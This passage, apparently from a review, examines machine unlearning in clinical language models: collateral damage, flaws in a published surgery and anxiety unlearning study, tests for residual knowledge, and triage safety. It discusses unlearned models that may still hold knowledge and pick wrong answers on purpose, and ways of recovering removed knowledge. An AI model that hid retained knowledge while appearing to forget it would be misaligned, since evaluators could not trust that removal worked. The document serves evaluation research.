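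### Forgetting patients who share a disease

The most relevant medical evidence comes from the tests in which Davoudi and colleagues removed the records of patients with the same disease. The model's loss of performance on other patients with that disease resembles the loss that removing one specialty might cause in neighbouring specialties.

The dataset has eight questions for each of its 8,820 patients, four about facts in the note and four that require combining several findings. The model was trained on six of each patient's questions, and the other two were held out. The usefulness score runs from 0 to 1 and combines five measures, including overlap and factual agreement with the reference answer. The table shows this score on retained patients who had the same disease as the forgotten ones. The smallest forget set held 5% of all patients, and the largest held 25% for cancer and 20%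 for infectious and immune diseases.

| Disease and method | Score after the smallest removal | Score after the largest removal | Patients with the disease left in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, RMU and SimNPO | 0.83 | 0.37 | 2,228, then 464 |
| Infectious and immune, RMU | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1,523, then 200 |
| Infectious and immune, SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1,523, then 200 |

On retained patients with other diseases, the score stayed between 0.90 and 0.95, so the damage, though severe, was local. An average over all retained patients would have hidden most of it, because only 7% of them had cancer after the largest cancer removal.

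That removal also took out more than four in five of the cancer patients. Training on the retained patients therefore included few cancer cases, which probably explains part of the decline. It cannot explain all of it, because the infectious group shrank even more but its decline was smaller. Davoudi and colleagues' infectious and immune category ranges from influenza to autoimmune disease, so its patients may have had less in common.

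A model retrained without the forgotten patients would still have trained on the remaining cancer patients' notes and questions, so it should answer those questions nearly as well as the original model. The fall is therefore collateral loss, but it does not show that the model had lost its general knowledge of cancer, because none of the questions tested that.

The forgetting was also incomplete. RMU's score for making the model forget the chosen patients rose from less than 0.2 out of 1 after the smallest cancer removal to about 0.6 after the largest. By then the model had become much worse on the cancer patients it should have kept. GradDiff and gradient ascent with a drift penalty made the model forget more thoroughly, but their scores fell to almost zero on retained patients with the same disease and to between 0.50 and 0.77 on the other patients.

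### Fresh questions, leaked terms and repeated tokens

A model can score high for forgetting without having forgotten, so Davoudi and colleagues added three checks. The first tested the models on questions held back from training. When the patients to be forgotten were chosen at random, the models at best forgot mostly the questions used in training, and new questions could still draw out information from the notes. When the patients shared a disease, the forgetting extended to the new questions. The held-back questions are a weak test of reasoning, because even the original model scored only about 0.2 on those that required it, compared with about 0.6 on factual ones.

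The second check looked for leaked keywords. For each patient, a program collected terms tied to the disease, such as "metastasis", and measured what share of them reappeared word for word in the model's answers. When RMU was applied to random patients, the share stayed at about 14% on factual questions and 25% on reasoning questions, regardless of the size of the forget set (the patients the model was meant to forget). For cancer patients, the share on reasoning questions fell from 24.6% to 12.7% as the forget set grew. A model could reasonably mention chemotherapy in any answer about a tumour, so a leaked term does not prove that the model remembers the patient. Only a comparison with a model that had never seen the patient would show how many of these terms come from the record, and Davoudi and colleagues do not report one.

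The third check counted answers that consisted of a single repeated token. After the largest removal of cancer information, the model trained using gradient ascent with a drift penalty leaked only 0.1% of the keywords, but about 95% of its answers were pure repetition. GradDiff's figures were similar. Without this check, the two most destructive methods would have appeared to protect privacy best.

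The results come from one base model, and three of the four methods changed only one of its layers. A language model assigned each patient to a single disease based on the note's title, although many patients have several conditions.

### How far this carries over to surgery and anxiety

These results fit Dolgova and Stich's theory that loss is worst near the target, and they show how strongly the method affects its spread. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul and Rudner (2026) applied three unlearning methods to each of six models, which had been trained to different degrees of separation between the subject to forget and the subject to keep. At the same level of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about four times less performance on the subject to keep under two methods and 1.3 times less under the third. Only the models differed, so the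 overlap between the two subjects inside them must have caused at least part of the damage.

Surgery is a harder case than encyclopaedia subjects or hazardous biology because it overlaps with most of the medicine that the hospital wants to keep. It is also a larger target, since operations come up in nearly every branch of medicine, while hazardous biology is a small part of biology. For the brain tumour model, questions about recovery after a resection are probably most at risk, followed by questions about the tumour's symptoms.

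Anxiety has fewer related conditions, but they resemble it closely. The cancer results are a reasonable warning that removing knowledge of anxiety could also damage knowledge of depression, trauma and obsessive-compulsive disorder, because the model in those experiments also had to forget some cases and keep others that looked much alike.

Zhang and colleagues drew their retain set from the neighbouring specialties, which should limit the damage. But Davoudi and colleagues also trained on the retained patients, and RMU still damaged the model's performance on those with cancer. We therefore cannot estimate from the published results how much is lost in the specialties around surgery.

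### A distance-ordered test around one specialty

The missing experiment would apply the idea behind the ripple curve to a specialty. A developer would remove surgical knowledge from a clinical model, then test the model on questions arranged by distance from surgery. The bands below are one plausible starting point, with a parallel set for anxiety.

| Band | Around surgery | Around anxiety |
|---|---|---|
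| Target | Steps of operations | Diagnosis and treatment of anxiety disorders |
| Nearest | Complications, wound care, when to operate | Depression, trauma, obsessive-compulsive disorder |
| Near | Symptoms of conditions that surgeons treat | Conditions that resemble panic, such as an overactive thyroid |
| Middle | Anatomy, bleeding, antibiotics | Other uses of the same drugs |
| Far | Asthma, diabetes | Bone and skin disease |
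| Outside | Non-medical subjects | Non-medical subjects |

Topics that a clinician considers distant from each other may be close in the model. *PrivUn* (2026) made models forget personal information from company emails and found that the damage followed the similarity of the gradients, with a correlation of about 0.55 under NPO, rather than the network of who wrote to whom. The test should therefore measure distance in at least two ways, by the meaning of the text and by the overlap between gradients in the model. Both can be measured before the removal, so the developer could fix the order in advance. A third option is the distance between the model's internal states, which Xu and colleagues used.

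Each band needs enough questions to detect a modest loss. If the original model gets 80% of a band right, chance alone could produce a difference between two models of about 11 points with 100 questions per band, and about 3.5 points with 1,000. Asking both models the same questions would narrow these margins somewhat. At 1,000 questions each, six bands would need 6,000, a small fraction of the number Rinberg and colleagues generated. A language model could write the questions from textbooks and guidelines, but clinicians would have to check them, because crowd workers cannot judge specialist questions. The correct answers should fall equally often on each letter.

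Some of the questions should come in pairs that differ only in what they ask for. For example, one could ask how to close a scalp wound and the other how to tell whether a closed scalp wound has become infected. *REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to patient records. In one of its settings, half of the patients to forget closely resemble patients to keep. Each band should also include questions that are phrased in a patient's own words and need written answers, since Ko and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores can hide a breakdown in such answers.

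The experiment would need several comparisons to show where a loss comes from:

- The developer should compare methods at the same level of forgetting, as Wybitul and Rudner did. Otherwise a method that removes nothing will appear to do no harm.
- A copy of the model should go through the same amount of training on the retained questions alone, which would reveal any loss that comes from further training and not from forgetting.
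- Another copy should forget a different specialty of similar size, such as eye disease. If wound care suffers just as much, the damage does not depend on closeness to surgery.
- A small model trained from scratch without surgical text, like the filtered models of Rathi and Radford, would show how well a model can know the neighbouring subjects when it has never learned surgery.

Comparing the unlearned model with the filtered model matters most for the disagreement about clean removal. If both do badly on wound care, then part of wound care depends on knowing surgery, and no better unlearning method could preserve it. If only the unlearned model does badly, the method is at fault, and supporters of the concept hierarchy could try to improve it. They would already have a strong case if the unlearned model fell to chance on questions about operations and lost no more than a few points on wound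 care and symptoms.

Most of the tools for this experiment exist. Rinberg and colleagues have released the code that finds neighbours and generates questions, and it accepts any source questions and any reference text. The experiment would mainly require clinicians' time to check the questions and computing power to train the filtered model.

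## What the surgery and anxiety experiments show

Zhang and colleagues appear to have published the only test of removing knowledge of surgery or anxiety from a clinical model. They report that their model lost most of its knowledge of surgery and kept almost all its other knowledge. But some of their figures contradict one another, and others are implausibly high or low.

### The reported results

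Zhang and colleagues split each question set into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They compared their method with complete retraining and with three existing unlearning methods: gradient ascent, SUGD, and AILS-NTUA, which won a 2025 unlearning competition. They ran each method three times with different random seeds. In the table, their forgetting rate measures how much the model lost on the target subject, and the accuracy columns cover the subjects it should have kept.

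| Method | Surgery, forgetting rate | Other specialties, accuracy | Anxiety, forgetting rate | Other mental health, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 89.2% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Complete retraining | 91.2% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 78.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 73.2% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| SUGD | 75.8% | 83.2% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| AILS-NTUA | 78.9% | 84.1% | 76.5% | 85.9% |
| Full method | 82.7% | 88.5% | 79.4% | 89.1% |

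When Zhang and colleagues removed surgical knowledge, accuracy on surgical questions fell from 89.2% to 17.3%, while accuracy on the other specialties combined fell by less than one percentage point. They report separate accuracies for internal medicine (91.8%), paediatrics (94.1%), and obstetrics and gynaecology (88.7%). When they removed knowledge about anxiety, accuracy on the other mental health questions rose from 87.6% to 89.1%. A small rise is possible because the procedure also trains the model on retained questions.

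They also tested versions of the method with one part missing. The last column of the next table measures how hard it is for an attacker to tell which questions a model was trained on, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attacker can only guess.

| Version | Surgery, forgetting rate | Other specialties, accuracy | Resistance to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection only | 78.4% | 85.9% | 0.85 |
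| Token weights only | 76.8% | 87.2% | 0.86 |
| Without added noise | 84.1% | 88.1% | 0.64 |
| Without the hierarchy | 79.3% | 83.1% | 0.87 |
| Full method | 82.7% | 88.5% | 0.89 |

On these figures, the two halves of the method work better together than alone, and the hierarchy matters most for protecting other specialties.

### How many questions the figures rest on

The test set is ten per cent of the 4,183 questions, or about 418. If surgery makes up the same share of the test set as of the whole set, about 78 test questions are surgical and 340 are not. In forgetting, the full method leads AILS-NTUA by 3.8 percentage points, or about three questions, and leads the version without the hierarchy by about three questions too. Its leads in accuracy on other specialties are larger, at about 15 and 18 questions respectively.

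Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat every baseline with p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand. Their averages and standard deviations do not support this. A standard t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the lead over AILS-NTUA in forgetting and about 0.01 for the lead over gradient ascent.

The scores for single specialties are even weaker evidence. If the 340 retained questions cover 14 specialties, each specialty has about 24 questions on average, and a score near 90% could be off by about 12 points. The paediatrics score of 94.1% therefore does not rule out a sizeable loss.

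The number of surgical questions is also hard to explain. The 782 questions make up 18.7% of MedMCQA's development part, but *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* reports that surgery makes up 8.15% of the test part. The two parts come from different exams, so their shares could differ. But Zhang and colleagues also count 15 specialties in the development part, while Pal and colleagues report results for it under all 21 labels. Merging orthopaedics and other surgical fields into surgery would explain both the larger share and the lower specialty count. It would also mean that the experiment targeted more knowledge than the surgery label covers.

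### What the forgetting rate measures

In every row but one, the forgetting rate is 100% minus accuracy on the target subject. For example, the full method has an accuracy of 17.3% and a forgetting rate of 82.7%, and gradient ascent has 26.8% and 73.2%. The exception is the original model, which answered 89.2% of surgical questions correctly. By the same formula its forgetting rate should be 10.8%, but it is reported as zero.

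This definition is a poor measure of forgetting. A model that guessed on every surgical question would have a forgetting rate of about 75%, close to the rates for gradient ascent and SUGD. To reach 100%, a model would have to get every question wrong, which it could do reliably only if it knew every right answer.

Zhang and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either figure is low. With F for the forgetting rate and K for accuracy on other specialties, their formula is

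$$\frac{2FK}{F+K}$$

For the full method, the formula gives 2 × 0.827 × 0.885 / (0.827 + 0.885) = 0.855, but the published value is 0.847. None of the five published values matches the formula.

| Method | Surgical accuracy | Harmonic mean as published | Harmonic mean from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete retraining | 8.8% | 0.782 | 0.851 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 0.723 | 0.771 |
| SUGD | 24.2% | 0.751 | 0.793 |
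| AILS-NTUA | 21.1% | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| Full method | 17.3% | 0.847 | 0.855 |

The ranking of the unlearning methods stays the same, but the full method's lead over retraining shrinks from 0.065 to 0.004. Zhang and colleagues' plain average of the two figures is also nearly equal, at 85.6% for the full method and 85.5% for retraining.

The retrained model is the standard that an unlearned model should match, so beating it would not be a success. The retrained model lost 9.4 points on the other specialties, presumably because it never trained on the surgical questions. If that loss is real, surgical questions teach a model a good deal about the rest of medicine, which would be the paper's best evidence that a specialty cannot be removed cleanly. The loss could also mean that the retrained model needed more training, since every method had the same three passes over the data.

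The results by concept level have a similar problem. The full method scored 94.3% on fundamental concepts, 91.7% on general clinical ones and 89.1% on specialty-specific ones, but 88.5% on all non-surgical questions. An average cannot be lower than every figure that goes into it, and the same mismatch appears in every other row. The two sets of figures must therefore measure different things, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

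### Scores below chance

A model without any surgical knowledge should get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. On 78 questions, a guesser's score will usually fall between 15% and 35%. The full method's 17.3% is near the bottom of that range. A guesser would get 13 or fewer right about 5% of the time, and 14 or fewer about 9% of the time, so the low score could be chance. If the three runs used different test questions, the score covers about 234 answers, and a guesser would score that low about once in 300 tries.

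The retrained model scored 8.8%, or about seven right answers out of 78. Random guessing would produce a score that low only about three times in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The anxiety test is much larger. Racha and colleagues have 15,868 anxiety questions, and on a tenth of them, nearly 1,590, a guesser would almost always score between 23% and 27%. If the forgetting rate again means 100% minus accuracy, the full method scored 20.6% and retraining scored 10.3%. A guesser would score 20.6% or lower far less than once in 10,000 tries. SUGD's 25.8% and AILS-NTUA's 23.5% are within the range expected from guessing.

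One innocent explanation is that the unlearned model sometimes wrote something unusable, such as a string of repeated tokens, and the scoring program counted it as wrong. If that happened on a share u of the questions and the model guessed on the others, its accuracy would be 0.25 × (1 − u). The share of unusable answers would then have to be 31% to explain the full method's surgical score and 18% to explain its anxiety score. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many answers were valid. Alternatively, the model may have kept choosing one letter that was correct less often than the others.

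The explanation that matters most for erasure is that the model could still identify some of the right answers and avoided them. Gradient ascent could train it to do this, because moving probability away from the right answer raises the loss, and on an exam question the easiest place to move it is to another option. The model could avoid the right answer more often than a guesser on questions it had not trained on only if it had some information about which option was right.

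Models sometimes systematically avoid one option. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer to medical questions with "None of the Above", which made that the right choice. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 chose it on only 9.7% of four-option MedMCQA questions, where chance is 25%. Several larger models also chose it less often than chance, which Guo and colleagues interpret as an active aversion to that option. These models had not gone through unlearning, so the comparison shows only that a score well below chance can reflect a preference.

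A model that avoids correct answers would leak information about them. Someone who discarded the retrained model's answer and guessed among the other three options would be right 30.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. They might do much better if they could see the model's probabilities and chose the option it rated least likely.

None of these explanations fits the retrained model well. Its training was supposed to have skipped the surgical questions, so nothing in it should have made the model avoid the right answers or produce gibberish on surgery alone. The model also started from a general model whose training data already covered surgery, so it should have scored well above 25%. Either "complete retraining" included some training against surgical answers, or the reported score is wrong.

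### The starting score of 89.2%

The original model's score is also too high. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models in September 2026 on 1,000 questions from the same part of MedMCQA that Zhang and colleagues appear to have used. The best two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 83.8%. The table gives smaller models' scores.

| Model | Parameters | MedMCQA accuracy |
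|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' original model, Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 89.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, specialised in medicine | 4 billion | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 54.4% |

The last row, from *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), is the most informative because Qwen2.5-7B is a larger version of the model that Zhang and colleagues used. A model with less than half as many parameters would probably score no higher. Zhang and colleagues say their model was pre-trained on medical literature, but MedGemma 4B was also trained for medicine and scored 16 points lower. A score of 89.2% is close to the 90% that Pal and colleagues give for the top candidates in these exams.

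The high score might make sense if the model had trained on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues say that a check for duplicates found less than 0.1% overlap between the training and test questions. But their privacy results suggest that the original model had trained on and memorised at least the training questions. They ran a membership test, in which an attacker tries to tell which questions a model trained on. The attacker scored 0.98 against the original model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

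(The membership results contain another slip. The resistance score is defined as 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, where AUC is the attacker's score. This gives 0.04 for the original model, but the paper has 0.52. The other rows of that table are correct.)

If the test questions were among the memorised ones, the model could have forgotten particular questions and answers rather than surgery. The test would probably also have covered more than 78 surgical questions. On all 782, random guessing would almost never score below 22%, so 17.3% would be clear evidence that the model was avoiding correct answers. This still would not explain why the retrained model scored 8.8%. It had supposedly never seen the surgical questions, so it should have scored roughly what Qwen scores without extra training.

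The anxiety experiment's starting score of 87.6% on other mental health questions is also high, but less surprising. On the questions that experts had checked, Racha and colleagues got 79.9% from GPT-4o and 69.7% from Llama-3-8B. They also found that training on the same kind of question raised the score of BERT, a much smaller model, from 30.3% to 74.5%. Experts had not checked most of the questions in the full collection, and some may be easier. A well-trained three-billion-parameter model could perhaps get most of the way to 87.6%.

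### A loss that falls when it should rise

Zhang and colleagues report that during unlearning the loss fell from 2.1 to 0.3 on surgical tokens and from 1.8 to 0.4 on memorised ones, but stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 on general medical tokens. They present this as evidence of selective forgetting.

Under the ordinary definition of loss, a fall from 2.1 to 0.3 would mean that the model had become much better at predicting surgical text. At a loss of 2.1, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.12, and at 0.3 about 0.74. Gradient ascent on the surgical questions should raise the loss.

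The results would make sense if the loss were some other quantity that falls as the model forgets, but Zhang and colleagues do not define one. They may also have swapped the labels, or the surgical tokens may have come from the wrong collection. The code would answer this and most of the other questions, but they do not appear to have released it. There also seems to be no later version, reply or independent replication that explains the figures.

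### What frozen parameters leave in place

Training changed only the adapters in the last four of the model's 36 layers, which limits how much the method could erase, regardless of the scores. For any text, the first 32 layers compute exactly the same internal states as before. Any information those states held about a tumour resection is still there, and a developer could train a small classifier on them that answers surgical questions as well as one trained before unlearning.

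Someone with the separate adapter files can restore the original model even more easily, by leaving them out. A hospital could prevent this by adding each adapter's contribution to its frozen matrix and releasing only the sum. That would help only if the hospital had first trained the model on its own notes, because otherwise the original is public. The surgical knowledge would still be in the first 32 layers.

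For the brain tumour case, this means the method might stop an ordinary patient from getting the steps of the operation, but could not justify claiming that the hospital's model no longer contains them.

### What the added noise protects

Zhang and colleagues also claim a formal guarantee of differential privacy, because their procedure adds random noise to each update. The guarantee compares two runs of a random procedure M, one on a data set D and one on a data set D′ that differs by a single example. For every set S of possible outcomes, it requires

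$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether that example was in the data. Zhang and colleagues report ε = 4, which allows the probability of an outcome with the example and without it to differ by a factor of up to about 55, so the guarantee is fairly loose.

Here M is the unlearning run, and D contains the exam questions it uses. Both runs in the comparison start from the same frozen parameters. Suppose the hospital had earlier trained the model on the notes of the woman who has withdrawn her consent. Her notes would have shaped the starting parameters in both runs, so the inequality would hold even if the finished model could reproduce her notes. To protect her, the hospital would have had to add the noise when training on them.

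The noise does seem to protect the exam questions. Without it, resistance to detection fell from 0.89 to 0.64, lower than the 0.71 for plain gradient ascent. But the exam questions are public, so nobody needs this protection.

Even for those questions, the guarantee may be weaker than reported. The amount of noise is set by

$$\sigma = \frac{q\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where q is the share of the data in each batch. Every training step reveals a little more about the data, so a run with more steps needs more noise for the same ε. The formula has no term for the number of steps.

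### What would show that the knowledge has gone

A convincing test would first have to show scores near chance on a large enough set of questions. Telling 25% from 28% takes about 800 questions, probably ten times as many as the surgical test had. If surgery makes up the same share of MedMCQA's training set as of its test set, the training set has about 15,000 surgical questions, which is more than enough. The test should also shuffle the order of the options and count unusable answers separately.

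Chance-level accuracy is the right target only for facts that a model cannot work out from general medicine, such as the choice of instrument. For other surgical questions, the developer would need to use the score of a comparable model trained without surgical text as the target.

A small change to Guo and colleagues' experiment could detect whether a model is avoiding the right answers. The developer would replace the right answer to each surgical question with another wrong one and leave the rest of the question unchanged. A model that knows nothing about the subject should choose the answer in that position about as often as before, while a model that had been avoiding the right answer would choose that position more often.

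The questions should also come in new forms. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models the same 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them. The two models specialised in medicine fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Exam scores therefore depend heavily on seeing the options, so unlearning by training on multiple-choice questions could teach a model to pick the wrong letter while leaving it able to describe the operation in its own words. Davoudi and colleagues found a similar problem with patient records, where new questions drew out facts that the model seemed to have forgotten.

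A language model can check written answers at scale. Nananukul and Kejriwal used one as the judge, and an independent expert who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. They also showed models only the four options and asked them to write the question. The strongest models reproduced about a quarter of the questions. This test would suit unlearning, since a model that can rebuild a surgical question from its options probably still knows something about the subject, although it may have inferred the question from distinctive options. Rewording questions lowers scores even without unlearning, as it did for 34 models in a study cited by Guo and colleagues, so the unlearned model's scores have to be compared with the original model's on the same new wording.

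For patient records, Sharma and colleagues add a membership test. They set aside 1,500 hospital records that the model never trains on, and an attacker uses the model's loss to try to tell the forgotten records from these. If the unlearning worked, the attacker does no better than guessing. Passing the test shows that the model no longer responds to particular records as if it had trained on them, but not that it has lost its knowledge of a subject, which it could have learned from many other texts.

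The most demanding test measures how quickly the model relearns surgery. The developer trains the unlearned model on some surgical facts and tests it on different ones, so that a rise in the score cannot come from the new training text alone. A model that has never learned surgery gets the same training. If the unlearned model improves faster, it still had some of the knowledge. The test is necessary because the researchers Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that unlearned facts are largely recoverable. Rathi and Radford ran a similar comparison for medicine as a whole, and their unlearned model needed far less text to relearn it than models trained without medicine needed to learn it.

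For surgery, training the comparison model from scratch on text without surgery would take a lot of compute. A test that takes less compute can still show that the removal failed. If training on a few hundred surgical questions restores most of the model's original score on other surgical questions, the knowledge was probably still in the model. With Zhang and colleagues' adapters, a developer could run an even quicker check by switching them off and asking the same questions again.

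## Whether forgetting makes a clinical system safer

No published study appears to have followed patients who used a clinical model before and after unlearning, so the evidence on safety is indirect. It comes from clinical studies of how doctors confuse anxiety or surgical complications with other illnesses, and from experiments on how models fail after unlearning.

### Physical illness that looks like anxiety

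Removing knowledge of anxiety could make a system that only tells patients how urgently to seek care less safe, even though it never treats anxiety, because some people who seem anxious have a physical illness. The best-documented example is paroxysmal supraventricular tachycardia, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring that causes sudden bouts of very fast heartbeat.

Lessmeier, Gamperling and colleagues (1997), in *Unrecognized paroxysmal supraventricular tachycardia*, surveyed 107 patients with this heart condition and found that 67% met the official criteria for panic disorder. Doctors had at first missed the condition in 59 patients, for a median of 3.3 years, and had attributed the symptoms of 32 of them to panic, anxiety or stress. They did so more often with women (65%) than with men (32%). Treating the heart resolved the symptoms in 86% of patients. All 107 had the heart condition,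 so the survey can't show how many people with apparent panic disorder have it.

A teaching case from the American College of Cardiology (2026), funded by a drug company, describes a woman who takes sertraline for panic disorder and has had short attacks of palpitations for years, often when upset. After an argument with a neighbour, she has a longer attack with breathlessness, sweating and tingling hands, and her heart beats 145 times a minute. The correct quiz answer is that this account is not enough for a definite diagnosis. Up to 90% of people with panic disorder have palpitations, and about a quarter of people with paroxysmal supraventricular tachycardia, a heart rhythm disorder, have an anxiety disorder. *Coincidence of paroxysmal supraventricular tachycardia and panic disorder* (Domschke, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2010) describes two patients who had both conditions and needed treatment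 for each.

A triage system therefore has to recommend an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Recognizing supraventricular tachyarrhythmias in female patients*, Moser-van der Geest, Keller and Slankamenac (2026) advise an ECG for every patient whose symptoms fit this kind of arrhythmia. They studied 278 people who came to a Zurich emergency department with palpitations and an abnormal or fast rhythm. Symptoms had started suddenly in 92.5%, but the median pulse on arrival was only 92 beats per minute, so a normal pulse after an attack is weak evidence against an arrhythmia.

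Doctors who miss a clot in the lung blame anxiety much less often than a chest infection. Kwok, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Misdiagnosis of pulmonary embolism and missed pulmonary embolism*, pooled 18 studies and found that emergency departments initially misdiagnosed 27.5% of patients with such clots, usually as having a chest infection or heart disease. The MDU, a British organisation that defends doctors against legal claims, reviewed 108 cases in which a clot was allegedly diagnosed late, 46 of them fatal. Doctors had blamed anxiety or low mood in six and a chest infection or pleurisy in 35. Removing a model's knowledge of anxiety would therefore directly affect few such cases, but removing its knowledge of breathlessness could affect many.

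The thyroid evidence is weaker. *Thyroid disorders, thyroid autoimmunity, and anxiety* (2026), a meta-analysis of population studies, found 38% higher odds of anxiety in people with an overactive thyroid, but the result depended on the statistical method. Case reports show that mistaking thyroid disease for anxiety can be dangerous, but not how often it happens. *Hyperthyroidism Masquerading as an Anxiety Disorder* (Sheriff, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a 33-year-old woman whose doctors first diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder. In *A case of thyroid storm caused by Graves' disease*, doctors mistook a sudden, severe thyroid crisis for a panic attack. More than 20% of patients die if such a crisis is not treated.

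### What a triage system needs to know about anxiety

The doctors in these studies mistook physical illness for anxiety. A model that had forgotten panic disorder would not attribute symptoms to it, and might send more patients for an ECG. The clinical evidence therefore does not show that forgetting anxiety would make every physical illness harder to catch.

However, forgetting would make the opposite mistake, missing panic, more likely. Panic attacks already account for many emergency visits for chest pain, and doctors often miss them, according to *Derivation of an updated brief multivariable prediction model to detect panic-related anxiety* (2026). About 70% to 80% of patients diagnosed with panic disorder in an emergency department return. A system that cannot recognise panic would add to these visits and delay treatment.

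Removing a model's knowledge of anxiety could also cause it to miss physical illnesses, because a forget set on anxiety would contain many of the warnings to rule out those illnesses before diagnosing anxiety. The table lists some facts that a triage system needs even if it never treats anxiety.

| Fact | What the system should do with it |
|---|---|
| A heart rhythm disorder can meet the criteria for panic disorder | Recommend an ECG, even if the attack has passed |
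| An overactive thyroid can cause tremor, sweating and anxiety | Suggest a blood test |
| A clot in the lung can cause sudden breathlessness and fear | Ask about recent surgery, immobility and leg swelling |
| Stopping alprazolam suddenly after long use can cause seizures | Get urgent advice before the pills run out |
| Sertraline can increase suicidal thoughts in people under 25 | Ask about them, and arrange urgent help if needed |

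The risk of suicide is the strongest reason to keep such facts, because people with anxiety disorders are more likely than others to attempt it. A model can handle this risk badly even with its knowledge intact. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, soon after its launch in January 2026. The service should show a crisis helpline to users who describe thoughts of self-harm. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), the alert sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones.

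The service also gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases three doctors had agreed were emergencies. Medical Economics reports that the service recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The model almost certainly had the relevant medical knowledge, so having that knowledge is not enough to make triage safe. Removing knowledge from a system with these weaknesses leaves less margin for error.

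A record of mental illness can also delay the diagnosis of physical disease. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* (2025) includes a study of 160 US veterans with oesophageal cancer. The median time from warning symptoms to diagnosis was 90 days for those with a psychiatric illness and 35 days for the others. A triage system needs enough knowledge of anxiety to avoid attributing every symptom to it.

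### Recognising complications after surgery

To recognise a complication, a system often has to know what the surgeon did. Tingling around the mouth and in the fingers is common in a panic attack, but after thyroid removal it may mean that blood calcium has fallen because the surgeon damaged or removed the small glands behind the thyroid. A system that didn't know where those glands are, or that this operation puts them at risk, could reassure a patient who needs a blood test and calcium. Clear fluid from the brain tumour patient's wound is a warning because the surgeon has cut through the membrane that holds the fluid in.

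There is little clinical evidence on this question. *The relationship between socio-demographic characteristics of patients and diagnostic delay* studied 156 patients with clots in the lung. The median time to diagnosis was two days for patients who had recently had surgery or an injury, and four days for the others. Doctors may have been quicker with the first group because they knew that surgery raises the risk of clots, or because they were already watching these patients closely.

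The steps of the operation matter less for triage, since a system can recognise an infected scalp wound without knowing which thread closes it. But Zhang and colleagues' forget set covered both kinds of knowledge.

### Patient records with several diagnoses

Two studies measured how unlearning affects diagnosis, though both removed patients' data rather than knowledge of a specialty. REMEDI, Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, has 39,250 records from patients who received critical care in one US hospital. Models use the notes available at admission to predict which of ten common diagnoses apply. Many patients have several, and pairs such as diabetes and coronary artery disease often occur together. Making a model forget one patient with both may weaken an association that is valid for other patients.

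The benchmark has three kinds of deletion request. In the simplest, 64 to 512 individual patients ask for deletion. In the second, the model has to forget 64 to 256 patients, half of whom resemble patients whose records are kept. In the largest, an institution has to delete 907 to 1,513 training records, or 3% to 5% of the total.

Sharma and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two small medical classifiers. The first was gradient ascent, with and without training on the retained patients. The second, adversarial unlearning, trains on deliberately altered copies of the records to forget, and one version also protects the model's most important parameters. The third, "bad teacher", trains the model to copy a poor model on the forgotten patients and a good one on the retained patients. The fourth, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions away from the original's on the forgotten patients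 while keeping its behaviour steady on the retained patients.

The table shows F1 on new patients, averaged over the ten diagnoses. The models had to forget 128 patients, half of whom resembled retained ones.

| Version | BioLinkBERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Retrained without the 128 patients | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent with retained patients | 0.64 | 0.60 |
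| Adversarial | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial with protected parameters | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Bad teacher | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Sharma and colleagues describe a trade-off between usefulness and forgetting, and they rate SCRUB the best compromise. For the largest forgetting requests, SCRUB was the only method that kept BioBERT close to the retrained model.

The trade-off is hard to see in their figures because the original models leaked little about which patients were in the training data. Their privacy score runs from 0, where an attacker can only guess whether a patient was included, to 1, and the original models already scored 0.04 and 0.06. After SCRUB, BioLinkBERT's F1 on the patients it was meant to forget was 0.65, slightly above the original's 0.64, so by that measure it had forgotten nothing.

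In the paper's table for 64 patients, the labels for the two versions of gradient ascent appear to be swapped, and the conclusion repeats the error. The paper also describes choosing the version of each model with the lowest F1 on validation patients. If that is not a writing error, the procedure favoured damaged models. For patient safety, the main limitation is that F1 combines missed diagnoses and false alarms in one number.

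### Missed cancers in image classifiers

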